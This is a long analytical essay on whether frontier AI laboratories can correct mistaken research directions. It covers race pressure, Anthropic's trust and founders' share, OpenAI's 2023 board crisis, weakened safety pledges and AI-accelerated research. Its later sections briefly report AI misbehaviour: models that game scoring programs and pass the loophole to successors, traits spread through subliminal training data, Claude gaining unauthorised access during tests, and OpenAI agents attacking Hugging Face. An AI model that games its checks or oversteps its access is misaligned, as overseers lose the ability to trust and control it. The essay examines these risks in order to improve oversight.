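A laboratory that releases a model a few weeks after its rival can still compete for most customers, but one that is six months behind may have little they want to buy. Laboratories therefore face real pressure to keep up, even if being first brings only a small advantage. They should still be able to make short delays, which fits what the companies did in 2026.

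People who believe in a decisive prize can answer that products are the wrong test, because the race models concern the first AGI, and a company whose AI could rapidly improve itself might gain a permanent lead. No laboratory has done this yet, so the earlier record can't rule it out. *Against racing to AGI* argues that people may overestimate this prize too, and that a country that races for it makes its opponents more likely to race.

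Restraint might even bring in business. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, another online essay, cites Anthropic's refusal to let the US military use Claude for all lawful purposes. It argues that such decisions have helped the company more than they hurt it, by making it look like the "adult in the room". That is plausible for companies that want a supplier they can trust. But Anthropic did not withdraw a leading model from its other customers when it refused, so the episode is weak evidence of how they would react to a long pause.

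### Who gains from saying that nobody can stop

An executive who says rivals leave no choice has an excuse to continue, and adding that only governments can solve the problem shifts the responsibility to them. Anthropic called for an industry-wide pause mechanism on 4 June 2026, days after reportedly filing confidentially for its share offering. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), a commentary from Fudan University, points out how close together the two events were. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, warns that rules written for laboratories with large legal teams would shut out newcomers.

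Lobbying is better evidence of what a company wants than its public statements. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accuses OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states while its leaders were calling for restraint. OpenAI replies that it is working on safeguards that no government has yet required. Both could be true, since a company may want national rules and still oppose a particular state's version.

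A company can benefit from making a correct argument, so the laboratories' self-interest does not show that they are exaggerating the pressure from rivals. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may support regulation because common limits reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. In his model, a selfish firm that would race without rules would vote for them. The laboratories' pauses are better evidence of exaggeration, because they show that a company under this pressure could still stop some of its work for weeks.

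Rivals may not be the only reason for continuing. Amodei objects to a general pause partly because he expects AI to bring benefits and believes companies can build it safely, and neither reason depends on what competitors do. thezvi relays the writer Scott Alexander's request that Amodei say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it, and presumes that Amodei would still oppose a full one. If so, Anthropic would not stop even if rivals were no longer a factor and F fell to zero.

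## Who can order a change, and whether written promises hold

If Amodei would carry on even without rivals, Anthropic would stop only if someone could overrule him. In most companies the board of directors can do this, because it appoints the chief executive and can dismiss him. Shareholders elect the board, so whoever holds most of the votes eventually decides who runs the company. OpenAI and Anthropic have changed this arrangement so that people other than investors choose all or most of the directors. At the companies that own Google DeepMind, Meta's laboratory and xAI, founders hold most of the votes.

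### Anthropic's directors and the trust that elects them

Anthropic's stated purpose as a public benefit corporation is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, and its directors must also consider the people its conduct affects. These duties permit an expensive correction more than they require one. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over how directors balance the different interests, and courts accept any informed decision by directors with no personal interest in it, unless no sensible person could have approved it. Directors who abandoned a profitable but dangerous training method would therefore be safe from most lawsuits, as would directors who kept it and could show that they had weighed the danger.

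The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to make the directors take the public purpose seriously. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes it as an independent body of five members with no financial interest in the company. Its single special share lets it elect and remove the directors who fill a majority of the board's authorised seats. However, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out. Nor can they dismiss Amodei themselves, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. If they wanted to end a research programme against his wishes, they would have to work through the board:

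1. The trustees learn of the problem. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes their right to advance notice of certain board actions that could materially affect the company, but executives may choose a training method without any board action.
2. They persuade the directors they elected, or replace those who refuse.
3. The board orders Amodei to change course, or appoints someone who will.
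4. Executives and researchers carry out the order.

The trustees would also need to understand the evidence. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists four trustees, with one seat empty: Neil Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. In mid-2026, before Stubbs joined, the business ethicist Ewan Kingston said that the trust seemed well equipped to judge foreign policy and economic disruption, but less equipped to judge the danger of losing control of AI. The board's safety and risk committee consists of the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis and a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

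The research on escalation suggests that people from outside the field may judge a failing method more objectively than those who chose it. But they depend on someone to tell them that it is failing, and most of the people who could do so work for Amodei. Evaluators embedded in the company could also tell them, if the evaluators' terms allowed it.

The trust has the right to fill most of the board's seats, but it could also lack a majority in a crisis if some of those seats are empty. Anthropic announced on 14 April 2026 that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority. Five weeks later one of the directors resigned. Kingston counted trust appointees in three of the six seats that were still filled, though he was unsure how Anthropic classified one of the other directors.

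### The founders' share and the employees' votes

Just before the public offering, Anthropic issued the founders' special share to a company that all seven of them own. The share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes, including in elections for the directors whom the trust does not choose, and issuing more stock cannot dilute it. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August that the aim was to help protect the founders from outside shareholders. Amazon and Google mostly hold shares without votes, so these suppliers can press Anthropic through their contracts but not at a shareholders' meeting. Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) reports that Google invested about $10 billion more when the company listed.

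A majority of the founders decides how the founders' share votes, so Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, need the support of at least two of the other five. If no majority agrees, the share's votes divide in the same proportions as those of the public shareholders. A split among the founders would therefore leave the decision to investors, who are more likely to object to slow growth than to a dangerous training method.

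Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, and together they own roughly a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of his or her stake, and would keep a say over the controlling vote afterwards. A 20 per cent fall from the offering price would cost a founder about $4 billion before the giveaway and about $800 million after it. With less money at stake, the founders should be more willing to order a correction that investors dislike, though the decision would still rest with the people who set the company's direction in the first place.

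The trust is meant to check them, but others can overrule it. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* warned before the filing that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust on terms that Anthropic had not published. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Harvard law professor Jesse Fried called this power a "kill switch". A supermajority of investors could end the trust and remove its directors. Fried approved because he thought trustees who feared dismissal would push the company in their direction without going too far.

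The October filing changed who can overrule the trust. On thezvi's reading, the founders can do so if Anthropic's other employees vote with them. Those employees receive shares that carry votes only on certain matters, and they receive them almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. Public investors could not overrule the trust by themselves, because the founders hold just over half of the ordinary votes.

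If the trustees wanted to stop a training programme and the founders wanted to continue, the trust would lose if employees sided with the founders. With the employees' support, the trust's directors could replace Amodei, and the founders could not vote to reverse the decision. Fried's argument was about investors restraining the trustees. Under the new terms, employees restrain them instead. Employees know much more about the models than investors do, but their careers and friendships are tied to the research in dispute.

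The founders would lose their share about eighteen months after most of them have left. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, fewer than three must remain in the founders' company for 90 consecutive days, and then a 450-day transition begins. The employees' votes end at the same time as the founders' share, while the trust keeps its right to elect most directors. thezvi expects this to happen well after the period in which Anthropic thinks the most important decisions will be made. The board would also divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so shareholders could not replace all the directors they elect at one annual meeting.

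### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold slightly more than half of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, partly to keep a profit-seeking company from having sole control of powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported that May. The laboratory's head, Demis Hassabis, can propose a change of direction, but he reports to Alphabet's chief executive, who answers to a board that Page and Brin can replace.

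Zuckerberg is chairman and chief executive of Meta and controls about 60 per cent of its votes. Musk merged xAI into SpaceX in February 2026 and holds most of SpaceX's votes. xAI began in 2023 as a Nevada public benefit corporation, which gave it a mild duty to weigh the public interest. CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI had given up that status by May 2024, so the duty lasted little more than a year.

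A founder with this much power can correct a mistake faster than a board that has to persuade a trust, an investor and several thousand employees. Zuckerberg replaced Meta's AI leadership within months of the Llama 4 release. But if he doesn't accept that something is a mistake, nobody can make him correct it, as the metaverse showed, so the decision rule depends only on his own estimate of p.

### The removal and return of Sam Altman

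OpenAI's board used its strongest power in November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board ran a non-profit that controlled OpenAI's commercial company. It owed its duty to the non-profit's mission and had no obligation to make money for investors. Altman was one of its six directors, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was the chairman.

1. On Friday 17 November the other four directors dismissed Altman, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave no examples. They removed Brockman as chairman and told Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, only minutes before the announcement. Brockman resigned that day, and three senior researchers followed.
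2. Over the weekend, investors and executives pressed the board to bring Altman back. Late on Sunday it instead appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Within hours, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI laboratory.
3. On Monday, employees published a letter threatening to join them unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. Nearly all of the company's 770 staff eventually signed. One was Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier and now said he regretted it.
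4. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had removed him, only Adam D'Angelo remained on the new board.

The directors had the legal right to remove Altman, but by Monday that right gave them little power. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power, had rights to use its technology and offered jobs to everyone who signed the employees' letter, so employees could leave without giving up their work. They also stood to lose money, because Altman's removal put in doubt a planned sale of some of their shares to investors, which valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. Some investors considered suing. The board could only threaten to let the company collapse, and according to the letter, directors had told OpenAI's executives that this might be consistent with the mission.

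The OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman was an imperfect test of whether a board can correct a research direction. Lawyers hired by OpenAI to review it concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their discretion. According to OpenAI's summary, the review found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the four directors who dismissed Altman, later said that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Former directors also testified that he had misled them, in a lawsuit that Musk brought against OpenAI and lost in May 2026, according to Gioino. If they are right, the dispute was partly about whether the board could detect a mistake, which it would have to do before it could correct one.

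Fried and Idan Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, argue that the episode harmed the cause the directors meant to protect, because Altman stayed while the directors and leading safety researchers left. They find only one earlier company that let self-appointed guardians override investors for the sake of a mission. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors with that power. In 2021 those directors announced that the company would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. After boycotts and lawsuits, Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights in 2022, the outcome the directors had tried to prevent. Unilever later separated itself from its ice-cream business.

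In both cases the guardians could make a decision but could not stop the people who controlled the valuable assets from getting round it. At OpenAI these assets were mainly the staff, so the board had reason to win employees over before it acted. The directors hardly tried. They surprised their staff, withheld their reasons and had no permanent successor ready. A board that published test results showing that a model was dangerous, and asked only to stop one training programme, might have divided the staff. Nobody has tried this, so the episode shows how a board can fail but is weaker evidence that any board would.

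### OpenAI since the restructuring

OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the shares and kept the right to appoint and remove every director. Its Safety and Security Committee can veto safety decisions and, under terms OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, can halt a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. When directors consider safety and security, they must put the mission ahead of shareholders' interests.

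On paper, this is more power than Anthropic's trust has, since the foundation chooses the whole board and its committee can act on a particular model. But Gioino reports that nearly all of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so to overrule the company they would have to overrule their own decisions. The exception is the committee's chairman, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, who attends the company's board meetings only as an observer. The committee's clearest power is to block a finished model, but by then a research direction may have taken years of work.

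Fried argues that OpenAI's current directors face no more legal constraint than those of 2023 did. He expects them to avoid drastic action for now, partly because Altman chose them, but says the structure also has to work with successors who may be less friendly. His concern is for investors, but someone who wants OpenAI to be able to correct a dangerous mistake could find the lack of constraint reassuring, because it also leaves directors free to stop a profitable programme.

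Some of the threats that staff and investors can make have weakened since 2023, while others have grown stronger. OpenAI now buys computing power from several companies, so no single supplier could offer its employees a complete replacement as easily as Microsoft did. But researchers have more well-funded laboratories to join, and their shares are worth far more than in 2023. A board that removed the chief executive while preparing for a public offering would put much more of its employees' wealth at risk.

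| Laboratory | Who chooses the directors | What could stop a correction |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The trust chooses a majority; the founders usually decide the rest | Founders and employees voting to overrule the trust |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | Overlapping boards; staff or investors threatening to leave |
| Google DeepMind | Page and Brin, through Alphabet | Alphabet's management or its founders refusing |
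| Meta | Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg refusing |
| xAI | Musk, through SpaceX | Musk refusing |

Even the 2025 settlement may not be permanent. Fried told Gioino that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify their agreement.

### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

A written promise can partly replace a strong board, because employees and outsiders can hold a company to it even if they have no power to dismiss anyone. OpenAI made one of the most specific promises of this kind on 5 July 2023, when it created a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI far more capable than people. It promised to dedicate 20 per cent of the computing power it had already secured to the problem.

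OpenAI made the pledge because it expected its existing safety method to fail. Laboratories trained models partly on people's judgements of their answers, and people would not be able to judge the work of systems much cleverer than themselves. OpenAI was funding the team to find a replacement before that happened. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have had one ready in 2026.

The team lasted ten months, until Sutskever and Leike resigned. Leike wrote that his group had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. In May 2024, Jeremy Kahn of Fortune cited people familiar with the team who said that it never received close to 20 per cent and that managers repeatedly refused its requests for chips. OpenAI said that moving the team's members into its other research groups would help it reach its safety goals. The company seems never to have published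 how much computing power the team used.

The wording made the promise hard to enforce. It covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, spread over four years, while the company's total was growing quickly. To use invented numbers, if OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, the team would have been due 20, or 5 a year. If the company used 50 units in the first year and tripled its use each year after that, the team's share would fall from 10 per cent in the first year to about 0.4 per cent in the fourth, without OpenAI breaking its promise. Employees who had understood the pledge as a fifth of all the company's computing power would have felt cheated well before the fourth year.

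OpenAI could fairly say that a fixed share was a poor rule, but it should then have announced a smaller number and explained it. Nobody knew in 2023 how much computing power the safety team could use well, and unused chips don't make anything safer. Demand for ChatGPT was also growing faster than OpenAI could buy chips. But the company published neither a schedule nor a record of what it had delivered, so outsiders learned about the shortfall only when the people affected by it resigned.

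### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Later promises allowed for competition from the start. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, then announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

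The reasoning is that if criminals can already get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, OpenAI prevents little harm by withholding that help and still loses customers. In the decision rule, F stays the same, but most of L has already happened or will happen anyway.

The weakness is that if each laboratory needs only to stay somewhat more careful than the worst, one reckless release allows all the others to loosen their rules at once. A second model can also add to the danger by being cheaper, easier to use or better at one step of an attack, and the company that wants to release it would be the one estimating the added danger.

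Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped a pledge that had been in its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023. The company had promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Under the third version of the policy, which took effect on 24 February, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). Transformer, a publication on AI policy, covered the change in *The end of voluntary pauses* (February 2026). Anthropic instead publishes plans for improving its safety measures, which it treats as public goals, and regular reports on the risks of its models.

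The old pledge already contained an exception, which the rewrite made the normal case. A footnote in the 2024 version said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed the same danger threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's model would then add little risk.

Anthropic's main reason was that stopping alone could make the world less safe, since developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told TIME that it made little sense for the company to bind itself while competitors rushed ahead. The company also said the policy had rested on assumptions that turned out wrong. It had expected tests to show clearly when a model crossed a threshold, but the results were often ambiguous. It had hoped governments would adopt similar rules for everyone, and they had not. One company probably could not meet some of the policy's strictest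 security standards.

*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues, less generously, that fundraising and competition drive Anthropic's decisions more than its formal safeguards do. The rewrite fits this claim, since Anthropic loosened the rule as its models approached the levels at which the rule would have constrained the company. It also fits Anthropic's explanation that the thresholds were ambiguous, since a company discovers such ambiguity only when its models get near the thresholds.

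### When a company should bind itself

Economists have a standard argument for making promises that you cannot later change. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott consider a government that does not want anyone to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for flood defences. People build there anyway, because they know that once the houses exist, the government will find it better to protect them. Each of the government's decisions is sensible at the time, but the result is worse than if it had been unable to change its mind.

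A laboratory that promises to pause once its models reach a certain level of danger is in the government's position. By the time a model is that dangerous, the company has paid for its training, customers are waiting and a rival is a few weeks behind. If rivals and the laboratory's own engineers expect it to break the promise, they have no reason to slow down or plan for a pause.

The argument assumes that the rule was right. If a threshold is in the wrong place, a company that can't change it will pause for no benefit, or miss a danger that nobody thought to include. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a laboratory reaches a threshold and there is a 40 per cent chance that the threshold is mistaken and the model is harmless. A needless pause does 20 units of harm, counted across everyone, and continuing with a dangerous model does 100. A fixed rule always requires a pause, so its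 expected harm is 0.4 × 20 = 8. Assume that a company free to decide avoids every needless pause but persuades itself to continue in a fifth of the dangerous cases. The expected harm is then 0.6 × 0.2 × 100 = 12, so the fixed rule is better. If the company made that error in only a tenth of the dangerous cases, the expected harm would be 6, and leaving it free to decide would be better.

The case for binding a laboratory depends on how much an approaching release distorts its judgement, and there is evidence that it does so somewhat. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone make biological or chemical weapons. Its policy required this, which is a point in favour of written rules. About a week earlier, however, it had narrowed the required security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated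 attackers inside the company.

The pauses of 2026 are evidence for the other side. OpenAI's framework had at least partly committed it to its pause over Astra, but no rule required Anthropic to delay its next model in November. Anthropic did so nine months after giving up its pledge, with Google close behind. A company that keeps its freedom may be more careful than its promises require, but outsiders who have to plan around it can't count on that, and neither can a rival deciding whether to slow down as well.

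Anthropic could have repaired its policy without keeping the sole power to loosen it. Under the 2024 version, the board approved changes after consulting the trust. The trust's appointees became a majority of the board only two months after the February rewrite. If weakening a safeguard had required the trustees' consent, Anthropic could still have replaced thresholds that didn't work, but it would first have had to convince people with no shares in the company. California now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, though developers may still revise them. A delay of some months before a weaker rule took effect would give employees and rivals time to object and stop a company from rewriting a standard in the week before a launch.

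Such a check would be only as strong as the trust. If thezvi reads the filing correctly, the founders and employees who wanted the change could vote to overrule the trustees who refused it. They would have to do so in an open, recorded vote, and some of the employees voting would be the researchers whose warnings the rule was meant to protect.

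## How AI that does AI research affects correction

AI that helps to build AI may leave people less time to notice a mistake. A laboratory whose research moves twice as fast can build twice as much on a bad choice before it finds out. A model can also pass its own faults to the successor it helps to train. But AI also makes it easier to test an alternative and to redo the work that the bad choice spoiled.

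Researchers call it recursive self-improvement when AI systems build more capable successors, and full recursive self-improvement when no human takes part. No laboratory claims to have achieved the full form. For now, AI's effect on a laboratory's ability to correct a mistaken research direction depends on how much of the research AI already does, and which parts.

### How much of the research AI does

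Anthropic keeps an index of the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it put the share at under 1 per cent in February and 26 per cent in August. Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to make the ratings, so the index is too high if Claude overrates its part in a project.

OpenAI announced that month, in *Research acceleration*, that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the system completed successfully.

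Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before 2025, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Coding is only part of research. If a researcher spends half her time on it and AI makes that half eight times faster, the same work takes 0.5 + 0.5/8 = 0.56 of the original time, so she can do about 1.8 times as much.

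Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree. He also disclosed that Claude had checked his mathematics but no second person had.

Employees' estimates of their own productivity are even less reliable. When Anthropic reported that staff felt four times as productive with its Mythos model, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what question staff had been given and how long they had spent answering it. METR (2026) had similar doubts about a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, because the sample was small and the questions were coarse.

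### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The best evidence comes from METR's 11-week investigation inside Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Its researchers saw data on training and computing power, reviewed the test scores of unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reproduces the main conclusions. The doubled pace of improvement mentioned earlier is relative to March 2024 to October 2025, and METR would not have been surprised by a true multiple of 1.3 or 3. Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores gave a multiple of 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

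METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If that share is right and the pace is now 1.9 times what it was, it would be about 1.2 times without AI.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. A person can finish her own tasks many times faster while the company still waits for experiments to run and for people to agree on what the results mean.

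METR's estimate has limits too. The benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much AI has improved generally. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, found an earlier acceleration that seemed to coincide with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. It cautioned that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose results are hard to verify.

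Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in reply that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. That reason is sensible, but the redactions mean that people who want to know whether Anthropic is going too fast must rely on METR's judgment for much of the answer.

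METR, which accepts no payment for its evaluations, found that Anthropic's public risk report of August "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, had earlier complained that big AI companies were jumping on a "hype train" about self-improvement, as Scientific American reported. But METR's findings make it hard to dismiss the acceleration as publicity, because a company looking only for hype would have overstated it.

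The understatement matters for correction because Anthropic's safety framework includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' report and concluded that the company had apparently crossed it. Anthropic promised to publish its own analysis. In terms of the five steps, METR's staff had detected something that Anthropic had not yet publicly accepted.

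### Whether the acceleration feeds itself

AI can speed up AI research without setting off runaway progress. Suppose each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce another improvement half as large. An initial gain of 10 leads to a gain of 5, then 2.5, and so on, and the total never exceeds 20. If each new improvement were as large as the last, the total would grow without limit. A September 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues found that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet self-sustaining.

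METR's later findings are compatible with this. AI mostly assisted people instead of working alone, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. It found no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but was not confident, because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

thezvi quotes a forecast by the writer Benjamin Todd that extends Anthropic's data on automation. It has Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The forecast needs a recent trend to continue through the hardest part of the work, where people still choose what to investigate. A laboratory deciding how to protect itself should still take the date seriously, because some protections take more than a year to build.

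### Flaws that pass from one model to the next

According to CBS News, Anthropic warned investors that its models could replicate their flaws in future models, and that these flaws would be "difficult to detect or remediate". The company added that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them and put safeguards in place.

A model can pass a flaw to its successor by writing examples the successor learns from, building the simulated environments it practises in, or scoring its answers. Suppose a model has learned to satisfy a scoring program without doing the task. If engineers then ask it to write or review scoring programs for the next model, it may leave the same loophole open.

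In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues showed that a trait can pass between models through data that seems unrelated to it. They instructed one model to love owls, had it generate lists of numbers, and trained a second model on those lists. The second model chose owls about 60 per cent of the time when asked for its favourite animal, compared with 12 per cent before the training. The researchers had similar results with a model that gave harmful answers, even after they removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and someone reading the lists would have found nothing wrong with them.

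The trait did not reliably pass between models built from different base models, so a laboratory that pre-trains a new base model may block this route. A new base model would not protect against a badly written scoring program, which can mislead any model that trains on it. As a precaution, the experiment suggests having a model built from a different base model produce or check some of the training data.

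When AI speeds up research, a flaw can spread to more models before anyone finds it. The Indian Express lists three unreleased Anthropic models whose training finished in July, in August or September, and in September or October 2026. If staff had needed three months to find a flaw in the July model, one or two more models could have finished training by then, perhaps with its help. Three months is realistic, since some of the unauthorised access that Anthropic disclosed in late July dated back to April. The company would then have to work out which models had inherited the flaw. The last model known to be free of the flaw would be several months old, so restoring an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, would lose much more work.

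### How AI can deepen lock-in

Automation can also make it harder to leave an approach that looks sound but is inferior. Mabrok (2026), in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, compares science to a walker who always takes the steepest way down and stops in the nearest valley, though a deeper one may lie beyond the next ridge. He argues that when AI speeds up work within an existing framework, researchers give up more by abandoning that framework.

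Suppose a laboratory's current approach yields 10 units of progress a year and a newer alternative yields 6, so the laboratory would give up 4 units a year by switching. If AI doubles progress on the current approach, because it was trained on thousands of papers about it, but speeds up the alternative by only a quarter, the yields become 20 and 7.5. The laboratory would now give up 12.5 units a year by switching, even though AI has helped both approaches and neither has become intrinsically better.

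Mabrok also argues that AI might help researchers escape a mistaken direction, because its training data includes abandoned ideas, unsolved problems and records of failure. It can search these for connections that no specialist would notice, and it has no career or grant to protect. He suggests building systems to match forgotten methods with current problems, look for patterns in a field's failures, and challenge a research proposal's assumptions as well as its details.

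His paper discusses science in general and does not measure either effect. His claim that AI has no stake in the old approach is too optimistic for an AI laboratory. Even without a career to protect, a model may favour familiar methods if its developers trained it on tasks, tests and code that all assume those methods. Managers also choose what the agents work on. If they assign nearly all the agents to developing the next language model, AI's ability to explore alternatives will make little difference.

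### Cheaper tests and faster rebuilding

The case for optimism is strongest where the main obstacle to a change is programming work. Genewein and colleagues cite Bun, a 500,000-line software project that was rewritten in a different programming language in under two weeks. A laboratory could attempt a similar conversion to replace its old training software, which weakens one source of lock-in. Genewein and colleagues also estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, repeating an experiment that costs $1 million today would cost about $62,500 in two years, which a small team with an unpopular idea could afford.

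However, a cheap test provides evidence only on the question someone chose to test. For example, small experiments would have favoured convolutional networks over transformers for images. Someone also has to judge the results, and AI has a mixed record of judging research.

The economics blog Noahpinion describes an Anthropic test in which AI systems proposed and tried out ideas on an open problem in AI safety. They improved performance by 97 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for two human researchers in a similar time, five to seven days. If results like this hold up, a laboratory could try many replacements for a failing safety method in the time it now needs to try one. But the comparison group was only two people, and the problem came with a score the systems could work to improve.

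In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. Repeating one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results. The test covered only two papers, authors may be hard on rivals to their own work, and both companies have since released stronger models.

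These tests suggest that AI helps most once people know what they are trying to improve. This makes it useful in the later steps of a correction, when a laboratory has accepted its mistake and needs a new direction, but less useful for recognising that the goal or the score was wrong. A laboratory could therefore go faster in the wrong direction while its ability to notice the mistake improves only slowly.

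Under the decision rule, automation might also change a laboratory's incentive to correct. AI should reduce C, the cost of changing course, but it also increases F, what a laboratory loses to rivals, because rivals advance further in each week the laboratory spends changing course. Suppose that AI halves C in the earlier example and doubles F.

| Situation | Cost before | Cost with automated research | Chance of error needed to justify a change |
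|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals continue | 5 + 4 = 9 | 2.5 + 8 = 10.5 | Rises from 45% to 52.5% |
| Rivals change too | 5 + 0 = 5 | 2.5 + 0 = 2.5 | Falls from 25% to 12.5% |

With these invented numbers, automation makes a laboratory less willing to correct a mistake alone and more willing to do so with others.

### Anthropic's 14-day wait

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic said it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to make future models more capable. Safety researchers can use the new model immediately. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time and has postponed full internal use of one frontier model.

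Amodei's principles for legislation include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long as the one his company adopted. He argues that AI may soon be able to build its successors without people, and that a compulsory wait would stop the process "from accelerating out of control". He says even a short wait prevents a new model from starting on the next one immediately.

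The effect of a wait before using a new model in capability research depends on how quickly that model would otherwise contribute to the next one. If that took 45 days, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about a third, to 59 days. A wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen it to between 105 and 135 days, up to three times the original. Research would slow by less than this, because people and older models would keep working during the wait. On Anthropic's 2026 schedule, the longer wait would have kept the July model out of capability research until September or October, by which time its successor had probably finished training.

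Past discoveries give a rough idea of what people could learn in the time available.

| What people had to find out | Time taken | Wait long enough |
|---|---|---|
| That the April 2025 GPT-4o update was unacceptable | Three days | 14 days |
| Whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet was too dangerous to release | Almost a week | 14 days |
| That OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face | About a week | 14 days |
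| How far AI had sped up Anthropic's research | 11 weeks | 60–90 days |
| That Claude had gained unauthorised access during tests | Up to four months | Neither, for the oldest cases |
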